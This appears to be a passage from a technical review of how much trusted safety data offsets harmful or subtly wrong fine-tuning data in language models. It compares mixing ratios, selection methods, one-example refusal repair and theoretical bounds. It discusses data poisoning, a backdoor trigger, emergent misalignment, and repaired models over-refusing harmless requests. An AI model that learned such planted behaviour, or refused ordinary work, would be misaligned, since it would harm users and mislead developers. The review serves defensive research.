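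| Misaligned answers (%) | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, nothing added | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| 1% added | 1.4 / 0.6 | 12.4 / 12.6 | 12.7 / 11.8 | 13.9 / 13.5 |
| 5% added | 0.6 / 0.3 | 2.3 / 0.8 | 4.4 / 1.5 | 1.4 / 1.3 |
| 20% added | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 3.1 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| 50% added | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
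| Same field, nothing added | 51.6 | 22.7 | 51.7 | 16.8 |
| Same field, 5% added | 51.7 / 52.8 | 21.2 / 21.7 | 52.0 / 52.4 | 17.2 / 18.2 |
| Same field, 50% added | 52.2 / 54.0 | 21.7 / 22.5 | 50.8 / 51.1 | 16.4 / 16.8 |

About 270 ordinary examples removed most of the general misalignment that 5,400 bad ones had caused. Selecting the examples rather than drawing them at random helped little with three of the four files at 1%. At 5% it clearly helped with legal and medical advice, but every figure comes from a single run. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, adding 5% lowered general misalignment after legal training from 40.8% to 3.2% with random examples and to 4.0% with selected ones. Selection was also slightly worse on security advice, but better on medical advice and code. The evidence that mixing helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this selection method does.

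Selection had a more consistent effect on coherence. With 20% random examples added to the legal file, the 7B model gave incoherent answers to 33% of general questions, compared with 23% when nothing was added and 13% with selected examples. Incoherent answers cannot count as misaligned in this test, so random examples look somewhat better in the table than they should. The 32B model gave fewer incoherent answers, and hardly any when the original model had written the answers to the added prompts. In that case, 1.7% of its answers to general questions were incoherent after training on the legal file with 5% added.

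In the same-field rows, the ordinary examples had no effect. The model still gave misaligned answers to about 22% of legal questions, and roughly another third of its legal answers were incoherent. Leaving the legal answers unchanged is a success for Kaczér and colleagues' purpose. They wanted the narrow behaviour to survive because they had in mind a provider that lets customers teach a model any narrow task, even a mildly misaligned one, as long as its character does not change elsewhere.

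The same result can mislead a developer whose legal data was contaminated by accident. The model's rate of misaligned answers is below 1% on the standard test for emergent misalignment, but its legal advice is no safer than before. The added general examples don't contradict the wrong legal answers, so the model can learn both, as GPT-4o did when Dubiński and colleagues diluted insecure code with ordinary conversation.

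Correcting the legal answers would take correct legal examples, probably many. In Ouyang and colleagues' coding experiments, 29% of answers were still poor or dangerous when a quarter of the training data was correct. A file with 5,400 bad examples needs 1,800 good ones to reach that proportion. Another option, which needs no trusted data, is to penalise the model for moving away from its original predictions. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, such a penalty lowered misaligned legal answers from 22.7% to 8.7%, and a penalty three times as strong lowered them to 0.6%. But the penalty restricts good lessons as well as bad ones. Even with the weaker penalty, the model could not learn a harmless form of arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings.

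### Openly harmful examples take more

When a training set contains answers to criminal requests, adding 3% safety examples does little to reduce harmful responses. In *SPARD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics and added harmful examples amounting to 10% of the mathematics data. The harmful response rate, averaged over four sources of harmful data, was 87.9%. Mixing in 3% random safety examples lowered it only to 73.6%. For a smaller Llama model, the rate fell from 91.4% to 82.0%. When science questions replaced the mathematics, the rate did not fall (40.3% without safety examples, 41.7% with them).

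Their own method uses the same small amount of trusted data much more forcefully. After each ordinary training step, which gives parameters θ⁺, the algorithm computes the loss T(θ⁺) on a trusted example. If the loss is at or below a threshold τ, nothing more happens. Otherwise the algorithm makes a correction:

θ_new = θ⁺ − min( (T(θ⁺) − τ) / ‖g‖², η ) · g

Here g is the gradient of the trusted loss and η is a cap on the step size. A step of size a down the gradient lowers the loss by about a‖g‖², so the first term in the brackets is the step size that would bring the loss to τ if the gradient stayed constant. Chen and colleagues call this a projection because it moves the parameters to the nearest point at which the trusted loss is acceptable.

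The cap probably determines the size of most corrections. The experiments use the ordinary learning rate, 0.00005, for η and 0.2 for τ. At a trusted loss of 0.3, the first term is then smaller than the cap only if ‖g‖² exceeds 2,000. So when the model predicts a trusted answer poorly, the algorithm usually takes an ordinary training step on that one example. Trusted data can therefore supply up to half of the updates even though it makes up 3% of the examples. With randomly chosen safety examples, the projection reduced the harmful response rate to 15.9%, compared with 73.6% for mixing.

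Chen and colleagues recommend a range of 3 to 10%, which applies only to training with the projection. In one test, they varied the amount and found the lowest harm at 3 to 5%, with slightly worse results above that. Using the same range without the projection could produce a model that answers most harmful requests.

Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, trained the version of Llama-3-8B without safety training on a mix of 1,000 customer examples and 1,000 safety examples. When 100 of the customer examples were harmful, the harmful response rate was 2.0%. Training on 1,000 safety examples first and the customer examples afterwards gave a rate of 48.1%, and increasing the safety examples to 10,000 lowered it only to 16.2%. Mixing also gave higher accuracy on the customer's mathematics task, at 47.9% compared with 43.4% when the 1,000 safety examples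 came first.

Ham and colleagues conclude that an aligned model is a poor starting point for fine-tuning. However, the models that started out aligned were also the ones fine-tuned without safety data, so the other models' advantage may come entirely from training on safety examples alongside the harmful ones. The full method they build on this finding assumes even more trusted data is available. It trains a separate teacher model on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts, then uses that model to filter the customer's file and guide the training.

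### Why the amounts differ

The recommended amounts of safety data range from 3% to as much as the customer data. The results for openly harmful data vary less when expressed as trusted examples per harmful example. The table includes the refusals that Qi and colleagues mixed with 100 harmful examples.

| Study | Contamination | Trusted examples | Trusted per bad example | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
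| Qi and colleagues | 100 harmful, no other data | 10 refusals | 0.1 | 72.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, mixing | 10% harmful | 3% | 0.3 | 73.6% |
| Qi and colleagues | 100 harmful, no other data | 50 refusals | 0.5 | 26.4% |
| Qi and colleagues | 100 harmful, no other data | 100 refusals | 1 | 23.0% |
| Ham and colleagues | 500 harmful in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 15.7% |
| Ham and colleagues | 300 harmful in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 | 4.3% |
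| Ham and colleagues | 100 harmful in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, projection | 10% harmful | 3% | 0.3 | 15.9% |
| Kaczér and colleagues, general questions | 5,400 bad legal answers | 270 ordinary | 0.05 | 2.3% |
| Kaczér and colleagues, legal questions | 5,400 bad legal answers | 270 ordinary | 0.05 | 21.2% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | None | 500 in 20,000 | None to count | 1.22 on a scale of 0 to 4 |

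For openly harmful data and ordinary mixing, the first seven rows suggest that one trusted example for every ten harmful ones achieves little, one for every harmful one removes most of the harm, and getting below 5% takes three or more for every harmful one. If this rough rule holds, adding 3% trusted data is enough only when the contamination rate is about 1% or lower. Developers rarely know the rate, so it makes sense to filter the file first, since each harmful example removed reduces the number of trusted ones needed.

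The rule is only rough because the experiments differ in more than their proportions. On a scale from 1 to 5, Qi and colleagues counted only a 5 as harmful, whereas Chen and colleagues counted every score above 2. By that looser standard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 19.0% of the requests harmfully before any fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues' figure of 73.6% would be lower under the stricter standard.

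The starting model matters too. With one of the four sources of harmful data and no defence, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a harmful response rate of 83.6%, while the 14B version reached 24.0%. But larger models do not always need fewer added examples. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, adding 1% of random ordinary examples to the bad legal data halved general misalignment in the 7B model but reduced it by only about a quarter in the 32B model.

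The projection result does not fit the pattern because the trusted fraction no longer matches the trusted data's influence on training. In plain mixing, trusted examples that make up 3% of the file have about 3% of the influence. A developer who cannot collect more trusted examples can still give more weight to the ones they have.

Emergent misalignment is another exception, for a different reason. Bad legal answers only indirectly change how the model responds to general questions, while ordinary examples directly teach it how to answer them, so a few ordinary examples are enough however many bad ones there are. In Wang and colleagues' health data, by contrast, even three correct answers from the same field for each wrong one did not prevent misalignment. Relative to the number of bad examples, general examples protect general behaviour far more efficiently than correct answers from the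 same field, although the two experiments used different models.

### Choosing examples on a fixed budget

Since checked examples are expensive, several groups have asked which ones to use when the number is fixed. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) reused Bianchi and colleagues' setup of 20,000 Alpaca examples and the same collection of safety data. They sorted the safety data by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. They then added 50 examples of one type at a time and found that refusals of harmful requests protected the model best. Much of a safety collection may protect the model less, including examples such as a harmless cooking question with a helpful reply. Their strongest method keeps only refusals of harmful requests and draws equal numbers from each category of harm.

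Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, also consider how the model already responds. Training on a refusal helps little if the model would have refused anyway. They tested this by pairing every harmful request with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on requests the model had answered unsafely gave better protection than training on requests it already refused.

To grade examples more finely, their method uses 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers as references. As in Li and colleagues' filter, the measure is the difference between an answer's similarity to the average refusal and to the average harmful answer. DataRx averages this refusal signal over all the model's layers and computes it twice, for the trusted answer and for the model's own answer to the same request. The score is

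(refusal signal of the trusted answer) − (refusal signal of the model's own answer)

For a request on how to deface Mount Rushmore, the trusted refusal had a signal of 0.140. The model's own answer, which began by calling the question thought-provoking, had a signal of −0.100. The example's score was the first signal minus the second, or 0.240. For a request about robbing the Louvre, the trusted refusal had a signal of 0.148, but the model already refused, with a signal of 0.172. That example scored −0.024 and ranked near the bottom.

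Chen and colleagues choose by relevance and diversity. An example's relevance q_i is its highest similarity to anything in the fine-tuning file. Among possible sets C of trusted examples, their criterion favours those with a large value of

∏ q_i^(2β) × det(L_C)

where L_C is the table of similarities between the examples in the set and β, which they set to 4, controls the importance of relevance. The determinant shrinks when examples resemble each other. For two examples with similarity s it equals 1 − s². Take two near-duplicates with a relevance of 0.98 each and a similarity of 0.95. Their value is 0.72 × 0.0975, or about 0.07. Two examples with a lower relevance of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.6 have a value of 0.19 × 0.64, or about 0.12, so the criterion prefers them.

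The next table gives harmful response rates, in per cent, for each method and for a random selection of the same size. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

| Study and model | Trusted amount | None added | Random | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 100 in 20,000 | about 58 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| | 150 in 20,000 | about 58 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| | 500 in 20,000 | about 58 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
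| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Aegis | 1% | 20.2 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Aegis | 1% | 19.1 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Aegis | 1% | 78.8 | 37.8 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, BeaverTails | 1% | 20.2 | 59.2 | 13.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, projection | 3% | 87.9 | 15.9 | 9.5 |
| The same, plain mixing | 3% | 87.9 | 73.6 | 74.9 |

Only the last two rows involve planted harmful data. In the others, models become less safe after fine-tuning on harmless instructions or ordinary tasks such as mathematics and translation.

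Pham and colleagues tested seven sizes and repeated their random choices ten times. By linear interpolation between their results, 100 chosen examples gave about as much protection as 132 random ones, and 150 chosen examples matched about 204. Choosing well therefore reduced the number of examples needed by about a quarter. At 500 examples and above, the difference in protection between chosen and random examples was less than one percentage point. In their abstract, they report a reduction in harmfulness of up to 41% with 0.05% additional data, but 0.05% would be ten examples, and they tested no fewer than 50. The 41% reduction matches their result with 100 examples, or 0.5%.

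Whether the model already had safety training affected harm scores more than how the safety examples were chosen. With 100 random safety examples, Llama 3 without safety training had an average harm score of 1.80 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the aligned version had 0.83. Selecting the examples instead of drawing them at random lowered these scores to 1.57 and 0.70.

The largest gain in the table, 45 points with BeaverTails, reflects the poor quality of the collection more than the strength of the selection method. BeaverTails should not count as trusted data, because adding random examples from it left Llama nearly three times as harmful as adding nothing, and one of its supposedly safe responses goes along with a request about slipping an insect into someone's food. When Zhang and colleagues ran the method of Pham and colleagues on this collection, the rate fell from 59.2% to 27.9%. Keeping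 real refusals and balancing the categories was therefore enough for about two thirds of the improvement.

On the cleaner Aegis collection, the method of Pham and colleagues gave harm rates of 6.0% for Llama, 5.7% for Qwen and 32.9% for Mistral. DataRx's rates were one to three points lower. However, the paper reports DataRx's Llama result as 4.3% in one place and 5.5% in another, and the higher figure would leave almost no advantage for that model. A separate test with 100 examples supports the idea behind DataRx more directly. Subtracting the model's own refusal signal led to less harm than ranking by the trusted answer alone in all six combinations of model and collection. For Llama with Aegis, the rates were 0.7% and 3.4%.

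SPARD's gain depends on both halves of its selection criterion. Choosing only the most relevant safety examples gave 16.5%, no better than random selection. Selection also made no difference in plain mixing, where 3% was too little to resist the harmful data, however well the safety examples were chosen. Gains may well be smaller in practice, because the trusted pool came from the same four collections as the harmful data, and one of these pairs each harmful instruction with both a harmful and a safe answer. Selecting for similarity to the fine-tuning file can therefore pick refusals of the exact requests an attacker planted, and few developers will have such refusals.

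Examples of refusing harmful requests work best for preserving a model's refusals, but they do badly against emergent misalignment. When Kaczér and colleagues left refusals among their selected examples, the 32B model trained on bad legal advice gave misaligned answers to 13.8% of general questions with 5% added, compared with 3.2% for random ordinary examples. The selected examples also did worse than random ones for medical and security advice. A developer who does not know which kind of contamination a file contains needs both refusals and ordinary helpful answers, but none of these studies measured how to divide a fixed number of examples between them.

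## Whether one trusted example can repair a damaged model

Mixing in trusted data helps a developer who suspects contamination before training. If the developer discovers it later, when the model already answers harmful requests, they can still try a short round of repair. *Safety at One Shot* makes the strongest claim about how little trusted data this takes, which is that a single refusal is enough no matter how many harmful examples did the damage.

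The trusted example is a question about how to bypass system security checks, paired with a refusal that recommends following security guidelines. The researchers trained the models on it for ten passes, or ten parameter updates, which takes a minute or two. They then tested the models on the 330 HEx-PHI requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses before and after the repair.

| Cause of the damage | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
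|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 → 0.0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 98.8 → 10.0 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4 → 0.0 | 100 → 17.0 | 100 → 10.6 |
| School mathematics plus 100 harmful examples | 93.6 → 0.0 | 97.0 → 17.3 | 96.4 → 10.0 |
| Obedient new identity | 84.5 → 0.0 | 81.8 → 15.5 | 90.3 → 9.7 |
| Backdoor, tested with the trigger | 92.7 → 0.0 | 82.4 → 18.2 | 92.7 → 10.6 |

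Each repaired model gave fewer harmful answers than the undamaged original. Mistral still answered about one harmful request in six after repair, because it was poorly aligned to begin with. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) left the same model out of its repair experiments because it refused only 16 to 18% of the requests in AdvBench, another standard test, before any damage. Llama gave no harmful answers to 330 requests, so its true rate of harmful answers on such requests is below 0.9%, with 95% confidence. Its accuracy in mathematics was 84.7% both before and after the repair.

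The backdoor result is the most surprising. After the repair, the trigger no longer made Llama give harmful answers, even though the trusted refusal doesn't contain the trigger.

### Why one refusal might be enough

The explanation in *Safety at One Shot* concerns the gradient of the loss on a refusal. Most of a model's parameters form large matrices, so this gradient consists of matrices too. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, writes each one as a sum

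g = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which every term changes the parameters in a single direction and σ gives its strength, from the largest down. The share of the gradient that the first k directions hold is

(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first 20 of about 4,000 possible directions hold 92%. The researchers also compared the directions of a single general refusal's gradient with those of the average gradient over a collection of refusals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the model and the refusal, so different refusals seem to change a model in much the same way. According to the paper, harmful examples change it in nearly the opposite way, so a few steps along one refusal's gradient would undo the damage.

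The evidence for parts of this account is weaker than it seems. The gradient of a matrix is a sum with one term of the form uvᵀ for each token in the text, so the gradient from an exchange of a few dozen tokens has at most a few dozen directions. Any text of that length, such as a cake recipe, would also give a concentrated gradient. The overlap between refusals is better evidence, but it depends on how many directions one keeps, since a large enough set of directions overlaps with anything. The researchers report no measurement to support the claim that safe and harmful gradients are nearly opposite.

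They also prove a theorem about speed. Under its assumptions, the number of updates needed to bring the loss within ε of its minimum is at most of the order of

r·(ℓ/μ)·log(Δ/ε)

where Δ is the initial distance from the minimum, r is the effective number of directions in which the loss curves, ℓ limits the curvature and μ measures how steeply the loss falls towards its minimum. The size of the model does not appear, and in the experiments Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. But the loss in the theorem is the loss on the trusted refusal itself. The theorem explains how quickly a model learns one refusal, and leaves open why it then refuses hundreds of other requests.

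The researchers found more direct support by changing the damaged models along only the strongest directions of the refusal's gradient. Changing 20 to 50 directions was enough to bring refusals back to about their original level. But the damage is not always confined to so few directions. Lee and colleagues restored refusals after short harmful fine-tuning by removing the two strongest directions of the parameter change. On Llama-3.1-8B, this repair brought the refusal rate to 99% of the original model's after three passes of training, but only 35% after eight.

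A simpler explanation is that harmful fine-tuning suppresses a model's refusals without erasing them, and that one example is enough to bring them back. Bianchi and colleagues needed hundreds of safety examples to teach refusal to a model that had never learned it. A result in *Safety at One Shot* also supports this explanation. *Safety at One Shot* searched 10,000 exchanges from a public Anthropic dataset for the best repair example and selected one in which the user asks to hear something bad and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand. That exchange reduced Llama's harmful response rate from 95.5% to zero. It contains almost no information about which requests are harmful, so the damaged model must still have had that knowledge. If so, one example of refusal may restore refusals to many kinds of openly harmful request that it never mentions, but only kinds that the original model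 knew to refuse.

### How much trusted material the repair used

The researchers chose their refusal from a larger trusted collection. They gathered 256 harmful instructions in 11 categories, had the undamaged Llama-2-7B-Chat write the refusals, and used bilevel selection to find the best pair. For a single example z, the objective amounts to minimising

E_harm KL(p₀ ‖ p_z) + E_task KL(p_ft ‖ p_z)

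KL measures how far two models' predictions differ, and E is an average over prompts. The predictions are p₀ for the original model, p_ft for the damaged fine-tuned model, and p_z for the damaged model after training on z. A good example therefore makes the model behave like the original on harmful prompts and like the fine-tuned model on the customer's task.

The repair takes much more than one trusted example. It also needs the original aligned model, which a developer may not have, and a set of harmful prompts. The paper defines those prompts as the harmful part of the fine-tuning data. A developer with a contaminated file does not know which part is harmful, and one who did could remove it and train again.

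Careful selection of the example contributed fairly little to the result. The researchers also repaired a damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat, which answered 95.2% of requests harmfully, using one refusal from each of 11 categories in turn. The rate fell to 0.6% with a refusal about illegal activity, 15.2% with one about financial advice and 16.4% with one about malware. The average across the categories was 7.4%, so even a poorly chosen refusal removed most of the harmful answers. Three refusals of vaguely worded requests, such as one asking how to cause damage, worked best, lowering the rate to between 0 and 0.3%. The published example also worked on several models, and another developer can copy it without repeating the search.

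GPT-4.1 received ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten. Its harmful response rate fell from 96.4% to zero, but this does not show whether one example would have been enough. Developers also need far more trusted data to test a repair than to make one, such as the 330 requests used here.

### What happens to ordinary requests

A model that refuses everything would also score zero on HEx-PHI. *Safety at One Shot* checks for this with tests of database queries, mathematics, summaries and general knowledge, where the repaired models scored almost exactly as before. None of these tests focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are the most likely to be wrongly refused. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes such refusals to harmless wording that appears in the harmful training prompts and that the model learns to treat as a reason to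 refuse.

An appendix discusses over-refusal for the version of the repair that changes the parameters directly. Many harmful answers remained when the correction strength was below 0.8, and the model began to reject ordinary requests when it was above 1.2. The researchers recommend a narrow range, between 1.0 and 1.2. They also found that repairing with more refusals lowered accuracy on database queries and added little safety.

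The sample answers suggest that the repaired model differs slightly from the original. When asked about making a bomb, the original Llama explained that explosives are illegal and dangerous. The repaired version declined in one sentence and added "Please follow safety guidelines", nearly repeating its single training example.

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) found much larger side effects in an independent test. It applied the one-example repair to models that had become less safe through fine-tuning on twelve ordinary tasks, and compared the repair with its own method. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions, and the harmful response rates were measured on 700 BeaverTails prompts.

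| | Fine-tuned | One-example repair | HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, accuracy on ARC (%) | 86.6 | 18.8 | 86.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, accuracy on Alpaca (%) | 39.0 | 15.2 | 38.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, average accuracy on 12 tasks (%) | 69.3 | 54.0 | 68.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, harmful responses (%) | 22.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, average accuracy on 12 tasks (%) | 73.0 | 66.6 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, harmful responses (%) | 19.2 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

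Five of the twelve tasks account for nearly all of LLaMA's drop in performance, and three of those five involve following general instructions. Its ARC score is below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so the model was probably refusing to answer or had lost the expected format. Researchers who rerun a competing method may tune it less carefully than its inventors, and a smaller learning rate might have avoided some of the drop. Still, the original tests of ordinary ability were few, and the claim that the repair doesn't reduce that ability does not hold in general.

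HyperSafe leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and adds a small network with 3 to 4% as many parameters. This network reads the model's internal activity on each prompt and replaces the answer with a refusal if the prompt appears harmful. To fit it to a new fine-tuned model, Aliev and colleagues run some prompts from that model's task through the model, average the activity in each layer, and feed the averages to a second network that outputs the small network's parameters.

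Average accuracy on four tasks was 58.7% with 10 calibration prompts, 61.6% with 50 and 61.7% with 200. The harmful response rate never exceeded 0.4%. Fifty prompts are therefore enough to stop the filter from blocking harmless requests, but they are ordinary task prompts and contain no safety examples. The trusted data was used earlier, to train filters for 18 fine-tuned models, and the second network learned from those filters. Training each one took about 7,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. When Aliev and colleagues left out the models, of the 18, that were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the harmful response rate rose from 0.05% to 4.88%.

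### Bad advice and emergent misalignment

All these repairs concern requests that a model should refuse. A refusal contains no information about what a drooping eyelid may indicate, so there is little reason to expect it to correct subtly wrong medical advice. *Safety at One Shot* does not test whether it does, and it does not test for emergent misalignment, which refusal tests can miss. HyperSafe would probably not help much here either, because it evaluates only the prompt.

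Repairs that use very few examples can also look more effective than they are. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-14B model on risky financial advice, then seemed to realign it with about 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

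Trusted examples from an unrelated field can partly repair a damaged model. Wang and colleagues, whose GPT-4o model recovered after 35 training steps on secure code, also tried correct health advice. After 35 steps on this advice, only 0.5% of the model's answers were misaligned. It still wrote insecure code more often than the model repaired with secure code, and some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. They suggest that unrelated data mainly stop the bad behaviour from spreading, while data from the same field reverse more of what the model learned.

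*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) reports less success with Gemma3-4B, a small Google model that accepts images. The researchers trained it on 1,500 examples of racist answers to questions about photographs of faces, then asked it about unrelated pictures. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment. The average was 1.4 for the original model and 70.7 for the damaged one. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated field lowered the damaged model's average by 42%, to 40.8. Steering, which subtracts a "misaligned" direction from the model's internal activity as it writes, lowered it only to 50.4.

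The scores look worse than Wang and colleagues' percentages partly because Gulati and Raval kept the worst of three answers to each question. Even so, the repair took more examples than the damage did and left more than half of the damage in place. Gulati and Raval also found that ten directions accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation in the damaged model's internal activity, so damage can apparently look concentrated in a few directions and still be hard to remove.

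Even a model that passes the standard test after repair may still be misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair models trained on insecure code by training them further on as many as 10,000 examples of ordinary, helpful conversation. The models could then pass the standard test, but they still gave misaligned answers when asked for a Python string. A developer who repairs a model should therefore also test it on prompts that resemble the suspect training data.

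## How large a trusted sample must be to represent the harms present

Developers usually want a trusted set to be representative, but it could represent the data that first aligned the model, the contaminated training set, or the prompts people will send after deployment.

Trusted sets of the same size can each leave out a harm that another includes, depending on where their examples come from. Suppose a bank fine-tunes an assistant on 10,000 customer letters and replies, and in 200 of the replies a careless adviser told people to overstate their income on loan applications. The model's original safety data consisted of refusals to help with weapons, drugs and hacking. Once deployed, the assistant will also hear from customers in despair over their debts. A trusted set of 300 standard refusals resembles the original safety data but contains nothing about loan applications. If the bank instead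 checks and corrects 300 random letters from its own file, about six will concern overstated income, but probably none will mention weapons or suicide. A sample of 300 messages from last year's chat service would include desperate customers but perhaps no loan applications.

### What resemblance achieves in practice

Few developers can compare a trusted set with a model's original safety data, because model makers rarely publish it. OLMo 2's safety data is an exception, and Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, measured how closely several datasets resemble it on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no detectable difference. Three public safety datasets averaged 0.29 for prompts and 0.24 for responses. A safety dataset that OLMo 2 generated itself scored 0.46 for prompts and 0.65 for responses.

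When mixed into ordinary fine-tuning data at 10%, the self-written examples preserved refusals about as well as the original safety data. The harmful response rate was 0.5% with the self-written examples, 0.6% with the original data, and 0.95% with neither. But resemblance to the original data does not explain all the results. Two of the public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, resemble it about equally, yet the rate was 2.5% with Aegis and 14.0% with BeaverTails, whose answers are less reliable.

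A lopsided trusted set may work better than a faithful copy of a model's own safety behaviour. When Fang and colleagues had Llama 3 write its own examples, mixing in the unedited collection lowered the harmful response rate only from 6.3% to 5.9%. Removing the unsafe answers lowered it to 5.0%, and replacing them with safe ones lowered it to 0.6%. Fewer than a tenth of the examples had needed a new answer, but the researchers made them up to half of the trusted set. This sample protected the model much better than the faithful one because it concentrated on requests the model had been getting wrong.

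Resemblance to the customer's file can matter a great deal too, even when it is only a matter of format. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, fine-tuned models on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, after rewriting the questions to encourage unconditional obedience. They then mixed in safety examples, either in their usual form or paraphrased by another model to match the format and style of the file. With 10% safety examples, GPT-3.5 gave these rates of harmful responses:

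| How the file was rewritten | Nothing added | Usual safety examples | Paraphrased safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient identity | 56.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Direct instructions | 29.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 28.3% | 12.1% | 0% |

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, mixing in 1% of paraphrased examples often worked better than mixing in 50% of the usual ones. However, the harmful test requests used the same templates as the fine-tuning file. The paraphrased examples therefore resembled both the file and the test requests, so it is unclear which resemblance made them more effective. Paraphrasing must also be repeated for every customer, and it led to more refusals of harmless requests than the other ways of mixing. Eiras and colleagues warn that an attacker could write a file designed to mislead the paraphrasing model.

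### A bound on what fine-tuning can undo

The four researchers who developed SEAL also worked out what resemblance to the original safety data can guarantee. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, consider a model that minimises

U(θ) + λ T(θ)

where U is its average loss on the fine-tuning data, T is its average loss on proxy safety data, and λ is the penalty strength. In plain mixing, with trusted fraction r, Fang and colleagues note that λ equals r/(1 − r), so a 10% mix gives λ = 1/9.

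The safety gap G is the amount by which the fine-tuned model's average loss on the original safety data exceeds the lowest possible. With the constants from the proof, the theorem states that

G ≤ 2C/λ + 4C·d_prompts + 4C·d_responses + KL

Here C is the largest loss the model can have on any single answer. The two distances d measure how much the proxy's prompts and responses differ from the original ones, and KL is a second measure of the difference in responses. The first term comes from the competition between the two goals. If the model's proxy loss were far above its minimum, a model that fitted the proxy perfectly would have a lower combined loss, even if it did as badly as possible on the customer's task. The other terms arise because safety is measured on the proxy but matters on the original data.

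The distance in the theorem is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the shares that two distributions give to any one set of prompts. If requests about self-harm make up 4% of the original safety prompts and the proxy has none, the distance is at least 0.04. If a second harm type with a share of 2% is also missing, the distance is at least 0.06. In general, the distance is at least the total share of the missing harm types, however good the rest of the proxy is.

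This is an upper bound, so a missing type of harm can lead to a larger safety gap but doesn't have to. The model may still refuse requests about self-harm because it was trained to refuse other requests. The bound also does not cover harms absent from the original safety data. If those data contained no tax advice, a model with a safety gap of zero could still give dangerous tax advice.

The theorem has no term for sample size either. It treats the proxy as a distribution from which the developer can draw as many examples as training requires. The bound is therefore the same for 20 refusals as for 20,000 from the same source, even though a model can memorise 20 refusals without learning to refuse any other requests.

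The numbers also aren't much use for planning. The gap can never exceed C, because no single loss does, but with a 10% mix the first term alone is 18C. That term falls below C only when λ is greater than 2, which in plain mixing means that more than two thirds of the data are trusted. A developer can still learn the direction of each effect from the theorem.

The paper's experiments also used general instructions rather than harmful requests. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a set of such instructions answered by GPT-4, and treated it as the "safety" data. They then fine-tuned the model on other tasks with different proxies. Orca itself preserved the original behaviour best, followed by Alpaca prompts with GPT-4's answers, and then the same prompts with an older model's answers. Because the two Alpaca versions share their prompts, the difference between them must come from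 the answers. The results support the theorem on ordinary text, but the experiments didn't test whether the model still refuses anything.

### When the same prompt has two answers

A second theorem concerns how well the model learns the customer's task. Chen and colleagues define context overlap as the prompts that occur in both the proxy and the fine-tuning data. The task gap, defined like the safety gap but on the fine-tuning data, is at most

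λ Σ D(x) KL(x)

where the sum runs over the shared prompts, D(x) is a prompt's share of the proxy, and KL(x) measures how much the two sets of answers to it differ. Prompts outside the overlap add nothing, because a sufficiently flexible model can learn one answer for the customer's prompts and another for the trusted ones. Where the prompts coincide and the answers differ, the model cannot satisfy both.

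Chen and colleagues treat overlap as a drawback because it stops the model from learning the task fully. That makes sense when the customer's answers are good, but when they are harmful, the developer wants a larger task gap because it protects the model from fully learning to give them. With no overlap, the bound is zero for every λ, so the model learns the whole contaminated file perfectly, including the harmful answers, no matter how much weight the trusted data have. Kaczér and colleagues' model came close to this when it kept giving bad legal advice despite the added general conversation.

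If a prompt has b harmful answers in the file and t refusals in the trusted set, the combined loss is lowest when the model refuses that prompt with probability t/(t + b). One refusal per harmful answer gives a 50% refusal rate, and three give 75%. Qi and colleagues' model did better, with a harmful response rate of 23% at one refusal per harmful example, even though the refusals and harmful examples did not have to share prompts.

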